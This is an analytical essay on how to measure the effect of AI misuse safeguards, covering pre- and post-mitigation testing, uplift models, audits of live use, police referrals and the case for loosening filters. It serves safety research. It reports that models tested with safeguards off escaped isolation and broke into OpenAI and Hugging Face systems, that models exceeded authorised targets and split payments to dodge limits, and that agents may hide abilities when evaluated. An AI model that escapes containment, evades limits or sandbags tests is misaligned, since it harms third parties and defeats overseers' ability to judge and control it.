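In what the FDA calls a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes future changes and how it will test them, and can then make those changes without a new application. As of early 2026, the FDA had not authorised any device that changes its own parameters automatically. If a plan called for refitting a model whenever its recorded PPV fell, a successful intervention could lower the PPV and trigger the harmful retraining described earlier.

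## Testing AI models without their safeguards

Companies that build general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have a problem similar to the hospital's. Before releasing a model, the developer tests what it could help someone do in fields such as biology or hacking. If the results exceed a set threshold, the developer adds safeguards to stop the model's output or actions from causing harm, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, filtering requests and answers, and banning accounts. When the safeguards work, the harm does not happen, so the developer cannot tell from the absence of harm how dangerous the model would be without them.

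The terms used for risk scores carry over to AI models:

| Risk score | AI model |
|---|---|
| Score | Result of the developer's tests of dangerous abilities |
| Flag | The developer's finding that the model has passed a threshold |
| Untreated risk | The model's dangerous ability when nothing holds it back |
| Intervention | Safeguard |
| Recorded outcome | Harm in the world that someone traces to the model |

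Testing a model without its safeguards is like estimating a patient's untreated risk, with one difference. Untreated risk is already the chance of an event, but a model's dangerous ability usually leads to harm only if someone tries to misuse it. To estimate the harm, a developer also has to know how many people would try and how hard.

A developer can also withhold a model from the public. In *Claude Mythos*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes one such model, which the AI company Anthropic at first gave only to cybersecurity firms because it would have been so useful to attackers. This kept the public from misusing the model, just as jailing a defendant keeps them from missing a court date.

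### The same request with and without safeguards

Testing a model without its safeguards is the closest equivalent to a holdout group. It improves on a holdout group in one way, because a developer can give the same request to the model with and without safeguards and see both results, whereas a patient's outcome can be seen only with treatment or only without it. Researchers call testing without the safeguards pre-mitigation testing and testing with them post-mitigation testing.

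Suppose testers send 100 dangerous requests to each of two models and count the useful answers:

| | Without safeguards | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 7 |
| Model B | 7 | 7 |

Someone who tests only the released versions will find the two models equally safe. But model A's safety depends entirely on its safeguards, and if they fail, it will give ten times as many useful answers as model B.

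Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that developers should publish both results. They define a pre-mitigation model as one that refuses no requests. Each combination of results calls for a different response:

| Dangerous ability without safeguards | Refusal with safeguards | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|
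| Not found | Strong | Release the model, probably even as open weights (files that anyone can download and run) |
| Not found | Weak | Probably release it, but build better safeguards before the next, more capable model |
| Found | Strong | Offer restricted access through its own servers, and protect the model's files from theft |
| Found | Weak | Strengthen the safeguards before any release |

Testers may miss a dangerous ability that better prompts or tools would bring out. They may also miss ways around the safeguards. Tests of a model's abilities and tests of its safeguards therefore both give lower bounds on the harm an attacker could cause.

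To illustrate the scheme, Bowen and colleagues tested four models that were leading at the time. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used about 400 multiple-choice questions on chemistry that were mild enough for the models to answer. They then had a model rewrite the questions as realistic dangerous requests, kept the 39 that a safety filter rated unsafe, and measured how often each model complied:

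| Model | Correct on multiple choice | Complied with dangerous requests |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | 10–15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | 10–15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 10–15% |

*Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025), a summary of the work, uses limits of 60% for knowledge and 20% for compliance, and calls both arbitrary. GPT-4o exceeds both limits, so its developer, OpenAI, would have to improve its safeguards. o1 has about the same knowledge but refuses most of the requests, so OpenAI could offer it through its servers. If the knowledge limit were 80%, all four models would pass, and GPT-4o's weak refusals would matter mainly for its successors. Even with only 39 requests, the compliance gap (about 20 against 4 to 6) is too large to be due to chance. The knowledge test is weaker evidence, since a model can answer chemistry questions without being much use to someone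 trying to make a weapon.

### What developers have reported

Bowen and colleagues found that only one of six developers had clearly reported both kinds of test:

| Developer and model | Tests without safeguards | Tests with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Anthropic, Claude 3 and 3.5 | Yes, on a "low-refusal" version that it did not define | No |
| Google, Gemini 1.5 | No | Yes, but without refusal rates |
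| Meta, Llama 3.1 | One sentence about weapons risks that did not specify the version | The same sentence |
| Alibaba, Qwen | No | A brief test |
| DeepSeek | No | No |

Outside testers, including the UK government's AI institute, mostly examined the released versions.

Bowen and colleagues respond to the objection that a developer needs only one good argument for safety, either that the model lacks the ability to cause harm or that it reliably refuses. They reply that tests should also guide planning. A weak model's refusals suggest how well the safeguards might hold on a stronger one, and a strong model's abilities show how bad a failure of its safeguards would be. To the objection that tests can underestimate a model's abilities, they reply that developers should leave a safety margin. They accept that their scheme mainly addresses misuse by people rather than models that pursue goals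 of their own. They also accept that creating an unrestricted version adds a security risk, which they think developers can manage by limiting access to it.

By 2026, two of the leading developers were reporting more about what their models can do with fewer safeguards. In June, Anthropic began releasing the same model in two forms. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the safeguards on the public version are a separate layer. When a query triggers them, as happens in under 5% of sessions, an older and less capable model answers instead. The other version has the relevant safeguards lifted and is for a small number of trusted partners. In November, *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) described the latest pair in the same way.

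Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the September versions bases its overall risk judgement on Mythos 5.1, the version with looser safeguards. Anthropic concluded that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, with some uncertainty, that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. For the public version, Fable 5.1, it reported finding no evidence of a critical way around the safeguards. These results are close to the pair Bowen and colleagues asked for, but Mythos still has some safeguards, so its results may understate what the model could do with none. For an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported hacking tests of the model "operating without safeguards".

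The two versions do not create a holdout group, because Anthropic chooses who gets Mythos. If Mythos users caused no harm, that might only mean that Anthropic had vetted them well.

In September, OpenAI (2026) described GPT-6 Astra as its first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. OpenAI also tested whether models facing a difficult task would go beyond the target they were authorised to work on. It reported a rate of 48% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" and 0% for Astra. This result is harder to interpret because, if Astra had its safeguards on, they could account for some of the difference. A fair comparison would test both models with and without safeguards.

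### A laboratory trial with the filters off

Testing a model's answers does not show whether people could use them to do anything. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) examined this with a randomised trial. The trial gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading AI models of mid-2025, and 76 could use only the internet.

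Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks, so AI gave no significant advantage. On the separate task of growing cells, 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. A later analysis pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62.

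The trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Hong and colleagues used models with their safety classifiers, the separate filters that screen requests and answers, switched off, so those filters cannot explain the weak result. Switching them off does not by itself remove the refusals that developers train into a model, so the trial falls somewhere between a pre-mitigation and a post-mitigation test. Refusals may have been rare, because each task looked like ordinary laboratory work, but any that did occur would make the models seem less helpful than they could be.

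Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of those with access to the models never uploaded an image for analysis. The models are also more than a year old, and Anthropic's finding about Mythos 5.1 suggests that AI can now help beginners more.

Evidence on newer models comes with weaker comparisons. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from an exercise in which Anthropic gave expert teams Mythos 5.2 and 16 hours to complete demanding scientific tasks. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. In one scenario, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished in that time without the model, and 14 of 16 said so in the other. Graders estimated that the work would have taken 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for an earlier model. No team worked without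 the model, so the participants' statements and the graders' estimate are opinions about an outcome nobody observed, like the experts' estimates for the cardiac arrest patients. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, participants' view of how much AI helped them fell between the second week and the eighth.

### From the strength of a safeguard to an estimate of harm

Developers also need to know how much harm a safeguard prevents. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how they could estimate this. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use in a given setting. The paper's example covers misuse by beginners with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

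The developer first hires a red team to try to get past the safeguards. Experts write a set of harmful requests, and the developer records how long each team member takes to get useful answers to them. Account bans would keep interrupting this work, so the developer only tells team members when they would have been banned. It then adds the time needed to get a new account, which a separate team measures, to the recorded time.

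An uplift model then compares three situations: no AI model, the model without safeguards, and the model with them. The yearly risk in each is

R = a × D × (average chance of success, given how long attackers are willing to work)

where a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The uplift, or the risk the AI model adds, is the risk with safeguards minus the risk with no AI model. Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time:

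p_post(r/Q + E(r)) = p_pre(r/Q)

Here p_pre and p_post are the chances of success without and with safeguards after a given amount of time. An attacker makes r requests at a rate of Q per day, and E(r) is the extra time needed to get them past the safeguards. If 100 requests take 20 days without safeguards, and the red team needs another 40 days to get them answered with safeguards, an attacker needs 60 days to reach the chance of success that 20 days would give without safeguards.

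Suppose there are 100 attempts a year, and an attacker who puts in the required time succeeds 10% of the time, while one who gives up earlier never does. With invented figures for attackers' patience, the model gives:

| Situation | Days required | Attackers willing to work that long | Successes per year | Added by the AI model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI model | 120 | 4% | 0.4 | – |
| AI model without safeguards | 20 | 50% | 5 | 4.6 |
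| With safeguards that cost 40 days | 60 | 10% | 1 | 0.6 |
| With safeguards that cost 10 days | 30 | 35% | 3.5 | 3.1 |

The safeguards in the third row prevent four successes a year. If attackers find a quicker way round them than the red team did, the model adds about five times as much risk (last row). The result is also sensitive to figures that no red team can measure. If 20% of attackers, rather than 10%, were willing to work for 60 days, the added risk in the third row would rise from 0.6 to 1.6.

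The red team measures only the extra time. Experts have to estimate the number of attempts, the damage and the attackers' patience. They can use tests of the model's abilities to estimate how much it helps, but in the largest trial of its kind, by Hong and colleagues, the pooled range runs from a slight hindrance to a gain of more than two and a half times. Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a "toy model with highly uncertain parameters" and state that some of its assumptions are false. These include the assumptions that AI affects the risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes, and that attackers make the same requests in the same order whether or not there are safeguards. Developers can choose versions of the assumptions that err on the side of caution, but they may stop heeding an estimate that keeps giving false alarms.

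Clymer and colleagues also simulated a sudden and complete failure of the safeguards. With their example settings, the risk took three months to cross the acceptable limit, so a developer who responded within one month would have been in time. Relying on such a response works only for attacks that take a long time and many requests, so it does not cover a threat that someone could carry out in a few days after a handful of answers.

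### Why the unsafeguarded model is not a true counterfactual

A developer can switch off a filter, but refusal training changes the model itself. Bowen and colleagues point out that developers may train a model to be helpful and to refuse at the same time, so a version without safeguards may never have existed. The developer then has to build one, and it can differ from the released model in other ways. In tests that Meta described as "without guardrails", the models still refused some requests. Results from an unrestricted version can therefore be misleading in the same way as the PREDICT heart model's predictions with the medication box unticked. Bowen and colleagues' results with open models from the Llama 3 family are somewhat reassuring. When they trained these models to stop refusing, the models refused far less often and kept their accuracy on the chemistry questions.

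Testers also differ from real attackers. Hong and colleagues gave participants a working laboratory and its materials, which a real attacker would have to obtain, but did not let them study outside the sessions, as an attacker could. Red team members may be more skilled than most attackers, but they can't break the law, and they are far outnumbered by members of the public looking for weaknesses. Clymer and colleagues propose using expert judgement to adjust for illegal methods and keeping the red team working after release. Evidence from live use can reveal some of what these tests miss.

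An AI agent, meaning a model that carries out tasks with tools, may also detect that it is being evaluated and conceal its abilities, as Lu (2026) warns in *Safe AI Evaluation*. This would break the consistency condition, because the outcome in the test would differ from the outcome in use. The safety case by Clymer and colleagues has to assume that the model does not conceal its abilities.

### The risks of the test itself

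Switching off safeguards can cause the harm they were meant to prevent. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking abilities of an unreleased research model and GPT-5.6 Sol in an isolated environment. It had disabled certain safeguards so that the results would reflect the models' true capabilities. While trying to solve the test, the models got past the controls that separated them from the internet and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

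Booth (2026) reports in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible. The immediate consequences were limited, but Booth notes that the same behaviour inside a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. When a hospital withholds a risk score from a holdout group, any harm falls on the people in that group, but this test harmed a company that had no part in it.

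The incident was also unusually direct evidence of what the models could do with fewer restrictions. OpenAI concluded that the safeguards in its products would have flagged the behaviour as unsafe. Those safeguards would therefore also have hidden some of the evidence. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests.

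Lu recommends relaxing safeguards only inside the test environment and keeping a second set of controls around it that the model cannot change, such as a block on public internet access. Monitoring should give the model no feedback, and testers should stop the run if these outer controls are under threat. The outer controls also limit what the test can measure. If they keep a model off the internet, the result does not show what the model could have done with access.

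After the incident, OpenAI announced in August that monitors would watch Astra's reasoning during training and evaluation and trigger a security response to interrupt high-risk activity. It also planned to recommend security controls to outside testers. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), the company said the incident had shown that isolated environments alone could not contain highly capable models. But if a monitor stops an attack and testers score the attempt as a failure, the model will look less dangerous than it is, so testers have to record each interruption and estimate how far the attempt would have gone.

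## Judging AI safeguards in live use

After releasing a model, a developer collects records of live use, such as blocked requests, banned accounts and any crimes that investigators trace to the model. If the records show little harm, people may conclude that the safeguards were unnecessary, a mistake known as the preparedness paradox. An auditor makes the same mistake by counting every flagged patient who stayed well as a false alarm.

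The evidence also doesn't establish the opposite conclusion, that the safeguards worked. Suppose that before a release, experts estimate a 10% chance that the model is dangerous enough to cause serious harm within a year if nothing stops it, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would stop it.

| | Chance before release | Chance after a year without serious harm |
|---|---|---|
| The model is not dangerous | 90% | 95% |
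| It is dangerous, and the safeguards work | 5% | 5% |
| It is dangerous, and the safeguards fail | 5% | 0% |

The quiet year rules out only the last row, so the chance that the model is dangerous falls from 10% to about 5%. If the experts had been certain that the safeguards would work, it would have stayed at 10%. A quiet record is evidence of low danger only to the extent that the safeguards might have failed, so anyone who believes they are fully effective can't also cite the record as evidence that the model is harmless.

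### The year 2000 repairs

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Governments and companies feared that essential systems would fail on 1 January 2000 and spent years checking and rewriting code. The United States alone spent about $100 billion, according to *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), a report by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem. Slate puts worldwide spending at $300 billion to $500 billion. Hundreds of problems followed, including late Medicare payments and a degraded spy satellite, but none caused serious disruption.

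The economist John Quiggin argued in *The Y2K scare* (2005) that most of the money was wasted. His evidence came mainly from countries that had done little. Italy's official Y2K body first met in February 1999, and the country repaired only critical systems. Eastern Europe almost entirely ignored the issue. Neither had noticeable failures, nor did the small businesses and schools that had made no repairs. In effect, Quiggin used these cases as an untreated comparison group.

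Defenders of the spending doubt that these countries were untreated. Computer Weekly's *Was Y2K a costly non-event?* calls the claim that Italy's government spent only £1.6 million misleading, because that sum covered only the running costs of its co-ordination effort. The Senate committee admitted that the calm abroad was somewhat surprising, but thought outsiders had underestimated how many repairs took place in the last two months of 1999. Countries that started late could also copy those that had started early. The Conversation adds that software companies sent out patches worldwide, which protected people who had done nothing themselves.

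Quiggin replies that if a country could rely on other countries' repairs, Australia should have done so too. That may have been good advice for Australia, but it would have failed if every country had followed it, because there would have been no repairs to copy. Comparing Italy with Australia measures only what one country gained from extra repairs when others had already made theirs, not the total effect of the repairs.

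The recorded outcomes are also unreliable. The committee found that 32 countries, including Australia, Britain and Germany, had reported no incidents to the official international website, although reliable news services had reported many. Companies and governments had no incentive to admit problems they could quietly fix.

Tests made before 1 January 2000 are better evidence of the Y2K risk because they do not depend on what happened on the day. Early in 1999, forecasters expected 2 to 3% of embedded chips, the small processors inside machines such as lifts, to fail. By the last quarter of the year, testing had cut the estimate to 0.001%. For this equipment, the sceptics were right that people had greatly overestimated the danger.

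The fault was real, though. In surveys before the date change, over 70% of companies had already experienced a related glitch, and the public had noticed almost none of them. Quiggin takes this as proof that most organisations could have waited and fixed failures as they occurred, except where a system had to run continuously.

He also explains that few managers chose to wait because they would be blamed for any failure, whereas they could credit repairs for the calm afterwards. An organisation could have tested whether repairs were needed by leaving a random sample of minor systems unrepaired and counting the failures.

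### Disasters that leave no observers

If the year 2000 computer failures had been severe, many people would have survived to describe them. *The Anti-Preparedness Paradox* (2025) considers disasters that leave no survivors. It imagines one civilisation that tracks and deflects asteroids and another that ignores them. The second either is never hit and considers its policy a success, or is destroyed and never evaluates the policy.

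Suppose 1,000 civilisations ignore asteroids, and each faces a 1% chance of destruction every year. After a century, about 366 remain, all with perfect safety records. If the yearly chance were 0.01%, about 990 would remain, with the same perfect records. A survivor therefore can't tell from its record alone which of the two risks it faced.

Philosophers dispute how much weight people should give to their own survival as evidence about a risk, but the dispute applies only to disasters that nobody would survive. Most harm from AI misuse would leave people who could report and investigate it. Even for an extinction risk, smaller failures and near misses leave evidence. A civilisation that deflects asteroids can count the ones that were on course to hit it, and that count measures the danger much better than the number of impacts does.

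### Counting attempts as well as harms

An AI developer can likewise count the harmful actions that a model or its users attempt, including those that the safeguards block:

| | Attempts | Blocked | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 100 | 98 | 2 |
| June | 1,000 | 998 | 2 |

Someone who counts only completed harms will see no change between January and June, even though removing the safeguards in June could do ten times as much damage as removing them in January.

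In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested two AI models in a simulated bank. They told the models never to transfer more than $1,000 at once or split a payment to get round the limit, then asked for transfers that broke these rules. The software blocked forbidden transfers in one set of runs and allowed them in another. On requests that required some arithmetic first, Llama 3.1 attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of the runs with blocking and completed one in 41% of the runs without it.

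Yu and colleagues conclude that the environment suppressed nearly half of the unsafe attempts. However, the two figures, 82% and 41%, come from separate runs, and nothing was blocked in the runs that produced the 41%. Where blocking was on, it should have stopped every attempt, because the simulation assumed perfect detection. The gap must have another cause, such as transfers that failed for other reasons or a model that behaved differently in the two settings. In one example, the model tried to send $2,000 in a single payment when blocking was on and sent two payments of $1,000 when it was off.

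A count of attempts can also miss some of them. In that example, a filter that checks one payment at a time would pass both $1,000 transfers and log nothing. The percentages are weak evidence about current systems, because the models were older and the prompts were designed to provoke failures.

The number of blocked attempts is an imperfect measure of prevented harm. One person who rewords a request twenty times produces twenty blocked attempts, and a chemistry teacher may trigger the filter without meaning any harm. A stricter filter will also raise the count by blocking more of the same requests. But people who expect a refusal may never ask, so the count leaves out the harm that safeguards prevent by deterring people.

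### Checking what the filter let through

The developer can find some of the missing attempts by reviewing a random sample of unflagged conversations, as a benefits agency might inspect random claims, but the sample has to be large. Suppose a filter flags 10,000 of the 100 million conversations in a week, and reviewers confirm that 2,000 of the flagged conversations are dangerous. They then read 10,000 unflagged conversations and find none that are dangerous. The true rate among unflagged conversations could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 30,000 dangerous conversations a week, so the filter could be catching as few as 6% of dangerous conversations. To show that it catches at least half, reviewers would need to read about 150,000 unflagged conversations and find none that are dangerous.

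Few developers may have the staff for that. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages it already has to review. Reviewers could read more of the conversations that scored just below the threshold and use inverse probability weighting to correct for the uneven sample. A second AI model could read far more than people can, but it may miss the same things as the filter. Both methods involve reading the private conversations of people who had given no cause for suspicion.

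### Bans and referrals to the police

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes a process much like that of a hospital risk score. Automated systems flag accounts, and trained staff review them in context and can ban users. A small number of cases go on to a deeper investigation. If a conversation points to an imminent and credible risk of harm to others, the company notifies the police. The document describes no random checks of accounts that were not flagged.

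The process failed publicly in 2026. On 10 February, an 18-year-old in Tumbler Ridge, a town in British Columbia, killed her mother and stepbrother, then five children and a teacher at a school, before taking her own life. OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account eight months earlier (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). Its abuse detection had flagged the account for "furtherance of violent activities" (Associated Press, 2026, *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago*). OpenAI considered telling the Canadian police but decided that the activity fell below its threshold for reporting it.

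Two weeks after the attack, OpenAI vice president Ann O'Leary (2026) wrote to Canada's AI minister that reviewers had not seen credible and imminent planning in June 2025, but that the company would refer the same account under its newer, more flexible criteria. After the attacker's name became public, OpenAI discovered that she had used a second account. The company's chief executive apologised in April. In September the province sued OpenAI in California, and its attorney general accused the company of refusing to share the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*).

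Like detention, a ban removes evidence, because a closed account can't break more rules. If OpenAI had judged its bans by what happened on the banned accounts, this ban would have looked like a complete success.

The attack revealed the failure. Eight people died, the police named the attacker, and OpenAI could then search its records for the name. No such event reveals a successful referral. If the police visit a user and no attack follows, the visit may have prevented one, or the user may never have intended one.

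OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026 and credits them with helping to disrupt violent plots. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, notes that the company did not give the number of arrests or charges, the total for any earlier quarter, or the number of users involved. Even with earlier totals, an increase would be hard to interpret because the company had loosened its criteria.

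Suppose the police stop every attack that a referred user would have carried out, and one attacker is never referred. The public record is then the same whether the referrals are nearly all mistaken or fairly accurate:

| Future attackers among 200 referrals | Attacks by referred users | Attacks by others | True PPV | True sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1% | 67% |
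| 20 | 0 | 1 | 10% | 95% |

The few known successes leave the same doubt about whether the person would have gone on to kill. In Florida, a man repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, according to a Korean news report by 박 (2026), *챗GPT에 살해 계획 털어놓은 美 남성 오픈AI 신고로 체포*. His plea establishes that he committed an offence, but not that he would have killed her. His lawyer said he owned no guns. In Brazil, the authorities held a farmer for 54 days over conversations with ChatGPT about killing his son. According to Rijo, the farmer denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that investigators received his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

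An auditor could use police findings that don't depend on the referral, such as whether the person had bought a weapon or travelled to the target's home. If OpenAI assigned borderline cases to reviewers at random, an auditor could also compare the outcomes of cases given to strict and lenient reviewers, as economists did with New York's bail judges. Attacks are so rare, though, that the comparison would need a more common outcome, such as a later arrest for violence.

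OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. The first is due in early 2027, according to *ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026). It will cover how effective the company's safeguards are, but Rijo notes that OpenAI has not committed to publishing any particular figures.

### An oracle that nobody reads

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposed a way to score an AI's predictions when people act on them. He considered an oracle, which is an AI that only answers questions. Suppose the oracle is rewarded for accurate predictions, and someone asks it whether a bank will fail. If it predicts failure, customers may withdraw their money and cause the bank to fail. The oracle would then be rewarded for predicting a failure that it had caused.

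Armstrong's "counterfactual oracle" avoids this by sealing some answers at random. Each time, after the oracle has answered, a chance device decides whether anyone may read the answer. With H equal to 1 if the answer stays sealed and 0 if people read it, the reward is

reward = H × (accuracy of the answer, judged by what then happened)

The oracle receives no reward when people read its answer, so influencing them can't increase its reward. Its best strategy is to predict what will happen if nobody reads the answer, which is Y(0). If one answer in twenty goes unread, people can still use the other nineteen.

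The sealed occasions are a holdout group. A hospital uses its holdout group to check a score afterwards, while Armstrong rewards the AI only on the held-out cases. Both methods fail if someone learns a withheld prediction and acts on it. Both also leave some warnings unread, here one in twenty.

### Where AI safeguards differ from risk scores

A developer could evaluate a misuse filter the same way, by letting it raise warnings without blocking anything in a random sample of conversations. That might work well for common, minor harms such as spam, but it would not work well for the worst ones.

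The first obstacle is that catastrophes are too rare to sample. If the chance of a catastrophe is the same every year, ten years without one would rule out only a yearly chance above about 26%, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a yearly chance above 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe.

Unlike patients, attackers also look for gaps. If one account in fifty had no filter, people would search for, share or sell those accounts, and the holdout group would soon contain far more attackers than the rest. The Tumbler Ridge attacker got around a ban by using a second account. Others may switch to another company's model, so the effect of one developer's safeguards depends on what its competitors do, much as Italy's safety in 2000 depended partly on other countries' repairs.

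AI models change faster than the evidence accumulates. Anthropic released new versions of its leading model in June, September and November 2026, so a year of records would cover several models with different abilities.

The final obstacle is ethical. A hospital can justify a holdout group if the outcome is mild, but an AI developer cannot justify turning off safeguards against biological weapons for randomly chosen users, because a single successful attack could kill thousands of people who never took part in the test.

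Developers can get some of the same information by sending staged requests through the live system. If red team members submit 200 known dangerous requests at random times and the safeguards stop 190, the estimated sensitivity is 95%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. Developers can repeat the test on each new model without harming anyone, but it measures sensitivity only to the kinds of attack the team thought of.

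### Whether a quiet record justifies loosening safeguards

Safeguards also turn away legitimate users and take staff time, so developers and governments have to decide how long to keep them. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this an "evidence dilemma" in the second *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. AI abilities improve quickly while evidence about the risks arrives slowly. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. The report does not recommend a policy, and each side of the dispute can cite one of these risks.

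Those who favour loosening the safeguards can argue that if every quiet year counts as a success, no result could ever show that the safeguards were unnecessary, and they would last for ever. Quiggin's account of the year 2000 suggests how much money people can spend when they reason this way. Supporters of loosening can also cite direct evidence from the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, in which mid-2025 models gave beginners no significant advantage on the core tasks, even with the safety filters off.

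Those who favour keeping safeguards can answer that effective safeguards would also lead to few recorded incidents. The record also comes from older models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 could help people with basic training make known weapons, so a filter that added little in 2025 may matter a great deal a year later. The record does include some misuse. Bengio and colleagues report that criminals already use AI for scams and blackmail, and that state-associated groups use it in cyberattacks. They also report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes reassuring test results less reliable.

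Removing a necessary filter may also cause irreversible harm, whereas keeping an unnecessary one for another year means some users are wrongly refused. This argument for keeping filters is strongest for those that guard against weapons that could kill many people, and much weaker for, say, one that stops novelists from writing violent scenes.

Both sides could agree to give an incident-free record little weight and rely on tests of the model without its safeguards. If the tests find no dangerous ability, with a margin for what testers may have missed, a developer has a reason to loosen the safeguards even if attempts at misuse are common. If the tests do find a dangerous ability, even ten years without an incident would not be a reason to loosen them.

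A developer can loosen a safeguard in stages, starting with vetted users or the least harmful kinds of request, and watch whether attempted misuse and confirmed harms rise. This would be a small version of the ward-by-ward launch in reverse. It works only if the developer can restore the safeguard. A company can restore a filter on its own servers within hours, but it cannot take back a model's weights once it has published them.
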